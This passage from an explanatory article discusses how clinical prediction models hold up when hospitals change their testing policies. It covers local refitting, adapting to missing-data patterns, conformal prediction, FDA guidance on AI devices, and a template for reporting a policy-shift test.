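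A useful warning gives a limit that a hospital can check in its own records. For the crude model at the invented hospital, the developer could write, "Do not use this model if doctors test more than 24% of patients without the disease." "Not for hospitals that test widely" would be too vague. A hospital would have to check again whenever its policy changed, which can happen quickly. Stanford's blood-culture orders, for example, dropped after a single announcement from a manufacturer.

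Restricting use can also harm patients at the excluded hospitals, because their doctors go back to whatever they used before, which may have been worse than the model even under the worst policy.

### Adapting the model with local patients

If the new site has records with known outcomes, the developer can refit the model there. Londschien and colleagues measured how many local patients are needed before refitting helps. With very few, the outside model worked best unchanged. With more, refitting it worked best, and with many, a new model trained only on local patients did best. They refitted their tree-based models by keeping the branches and updating the forecasts at the ends.

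For five of the more similar databases, the outside data was as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and it added nothing once data from 10,000 to 50,000 local patients was available. For predicting lactate or creatinine at the Chinese children's hospital, it was only as useful as data from about 100 local patients. These sites differed in their patients and equipment as well as their policies, so a site that differs only in policy may need fewer local records.

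Data from local patients can also help to choose between models trained elsewhere. Suppose one candidate uses only the causes of a disease, while another also uses a symptom that may look different in the new population. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that the number of local cases needed to choose reliably is inversely proportional to the difference in the candidates' errors. Halving the difference therefore doubles the number of cases needed, whereas it may quadruple the number needed if one simply picks the candidate with the lower error on local cases. No method can choose reliably when the difference is very small, but the wrong choice then adds little error.

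Refitting also has risks. In Pike's study, retraining on reduced records restored the benefit of observation patterns but made the model less accurate on complete records. A hospital whose policy keeps changing would have to refit repeatedly. And if treatment affects the outcome, refitting can hide harm caused by the model, as in the radiotherapy example.

### Adapting to new recording habits

When only recording habits differ, a model can sometimes be adapted without any outcomes from the new site. Zhou and colleagues published the main theoretical results in 2022, for records in which a missing value looks like a zero. If each value goes missing at random, with a fixed probability for each feature, the analyst can work out the best model for the new site from the old site's labelled records and the new site's features. The analyst needs to know how much more often each feature is nonzero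 at one site than at the other, but not how many values are missing at either.

An example with invented numbers shows why. The old site has a vaccination entry for 40% of patients and the new one for 60%. At the old site, 2% of patients with an entry fall seriously ill, as do 4% of all patients. If entries go missing at random and the populations are the same, both percentages also hold at the new site. Patients without an entry therefore have these risks:

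Old site: (4% − 0.40 × 2%) / 0.60 = 5.3%

New site: (4% − 0.60 × 2%) / 0.40 = 7.0%

The adapted model should forecast 7.0% for a blank instead of 5.3%. The calculation doesn't use the true vaccination rate. It also works when the new site records more than the old one, a situation that deleting entries can't simulate.

However, this adaptation gives only the best forecast possible from what the new site records. It also fails if omissions depend on the patient. If people vaccinated at pharmacies are healthier than those vaccinated in hospital, a policy of asking everyone would change the risk among patients with an entry, and the 2% would be wrong. Random deletion, a related method, made the models worse when Zhou and colleagues tried it on two real hospitals.

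A flexible enough model needs no adaptation if the records flag missing values and the change is a pure covariate shift, though it may have to be more complex to use the flags.

### Giving a range of outcomes instead of a forecast

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and turns each forecast into a set of possible outcomes. The analyst chooses a threshold so that the set contains the true outcome for, say, 90% of patients. To find the threshold, the analyst scores patients with known outcomes as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. If 90% of the scores are 0.6 or less, the set for a new patient includes every outcome with a forecast probability of at least 40%. A patient with a 45% risk of death gets both "dies" and "survives", so the doctor can see that the forecast is too uncertain to rule out either outcome.

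A single threshold may work badly for patients who lack a particular measurement. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, September 2026) tested separate thresholds for patients with and without the measurement whose recording rate varied most between sites. The study used three models to predict deaths in intensive care, first across 82 American hospitals and then across six care units of one hospital.

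For each of the two groups, the researchers compared coverage, the share of patients whose set contained the true outcome, with the 90% target. The coverage gap is the larger of the two differences. Separate thresholds reduced the average gap in all six comparisons, by a median of 1.9 percentage points, and five of the six confidence intervals excluded zero. But these figures pool patients from all the test sites. The table shows the results for each American hospital.

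| Model | Reduction in gap, hospitals pooled | Reduction in gap, within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.91 points | 0.45 points |
| Boosted trees | 0.34 points | −0.23 points |
| Neural network | 1.17 points | 0.04 points |

After adjustment for multiple comparisons, no within-hospital result was distinguishable from zero. Pooling lets errors at different hospitals cancel. If the target coverage is 90% and two hospitals of the same size have coverage of 85% and 95%, the pooled coverage is exactly 90% even though both hospitals are off target. Pooling also gives more weight to hospitals where the group in question is common, which is why the result for boosted trees changed sign. The last column is the relevant one for a hospital deciding whether to use the method.

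Coverage can also be high overall but very low for an important group of patients. With boosted trees and separate thresholds, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients but only 16.1% of those who died. You and colleagues raised coverage among those who died to 90.8% by setting thresholds according to both predicted risk and outcome, but then 63.7% of patients got a set containing both outcomes. Such a set is safer than a confident wrong prediction, but it gives a doctor little help.

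### Collecting more data

More data helps only if it addresses what made the result bad or uncertain. If the confidence interval is wide, the analyst needs more records of the same kind. If the records contain few or no cases like those the new policy would produce, the analyst needs data from a site with a different policy, or from a small trial in which staff order the test at random. If doctors act on something they don't write down, the hospital could add a box to its order form where they record the reason.

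The worst-case subsample shows what data to collect first. The developer of the sepsis model would want data on more tested patients without sepsis, preferably from a hospital that tests widely. Collecting data is slow, so a hospital already using the model needs a warning or a replacement in the meantime.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* that the guidance recommends managing a device over its whole life. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the guidance covers deployment and maintenance as well as the application to market the device. Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, writes in *AI as health care* that the agency increasingly expects developers to test performance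 across representative populations and monitor it for drift after release.

A test set can have the right mix of ages and ethnic groups without representing the range of hospital policies, for example if every hospital in it tests patients selectively. A policy-shift test would help fill that gap.

The FDA put the final version of the guidance on its agenda's B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is still among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

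In August 2025 the FDA also issued nonbinding guidance on predetermined change control plans. Such a plan describes how a developer will modify a device and assess the modifications, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. A developer could use one to propose refitting a model at each new hospital, with a policy-shift test after every refit.

Monitoring after release is less developed. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, writes that the FDA has authorised over 1,600 AI devices but has had no central way to track how they perform in use, and that a new contract is meant to change this. Hospitals can watch for policy shifts directly by tracking testing rates among similar patients. These rates are available within days, whereas a fall in accuracy can be measured only once the outcomes are known.

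In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before release and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators discussed frameworks for such products at a conference in October.

### A template for reporting the test

A report of a policy-shift test should let a hospital tell whether its own policy falls within the range the analyst searched. The example below uses the laboratory model from earlier sections, with 1,000 test patients.

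| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and data | Classifies patients as sick or healthy from a test order and its result; 1,000 patients from one hospital, half of them sick |
| Policy varied | Whether doctors order the test |
| Variables held fixed | Disease status |
| Range searched | Every policy that makes no decision more than 1.25 times as likely for sick or healthy patients (a share of 0.8). This covers hospitals that test 66% to 91% of the sick and 9% to 34% of the healthy |
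| Worst case in words | Doctors test 66% of the sick instead of 73%, and 34% of the healthy instead of 27%. The overall testing rate doesn't change |
| Performance and interval | Accuracy of 69% in the worst case (95% interval 66% to 73%), compared with 75% now |
| Alternative | Calling everyone sick is 50% accurate under any testing policy |
| Untested assumptions | Doctors choose whom to test using nothing relevant except disease status. Test results mean the same under the new policy. The records show who is sick even among untested patients |
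| Recommendation | Suitable within the range searched if 66% accuracy is acceptable. Other hospitals should test the model on their own records first |

The row of untested assumptions is the easiest to leave out because the calculation doesn't produce it. The analyst has to write it with people who know how the hospital works, and should name the facts that doctors use but don't record. "Doctors also consider how ill the patient looks" is more useful than "there may be unmeasured confounding" because a hospital then knows what to ask its own staff.
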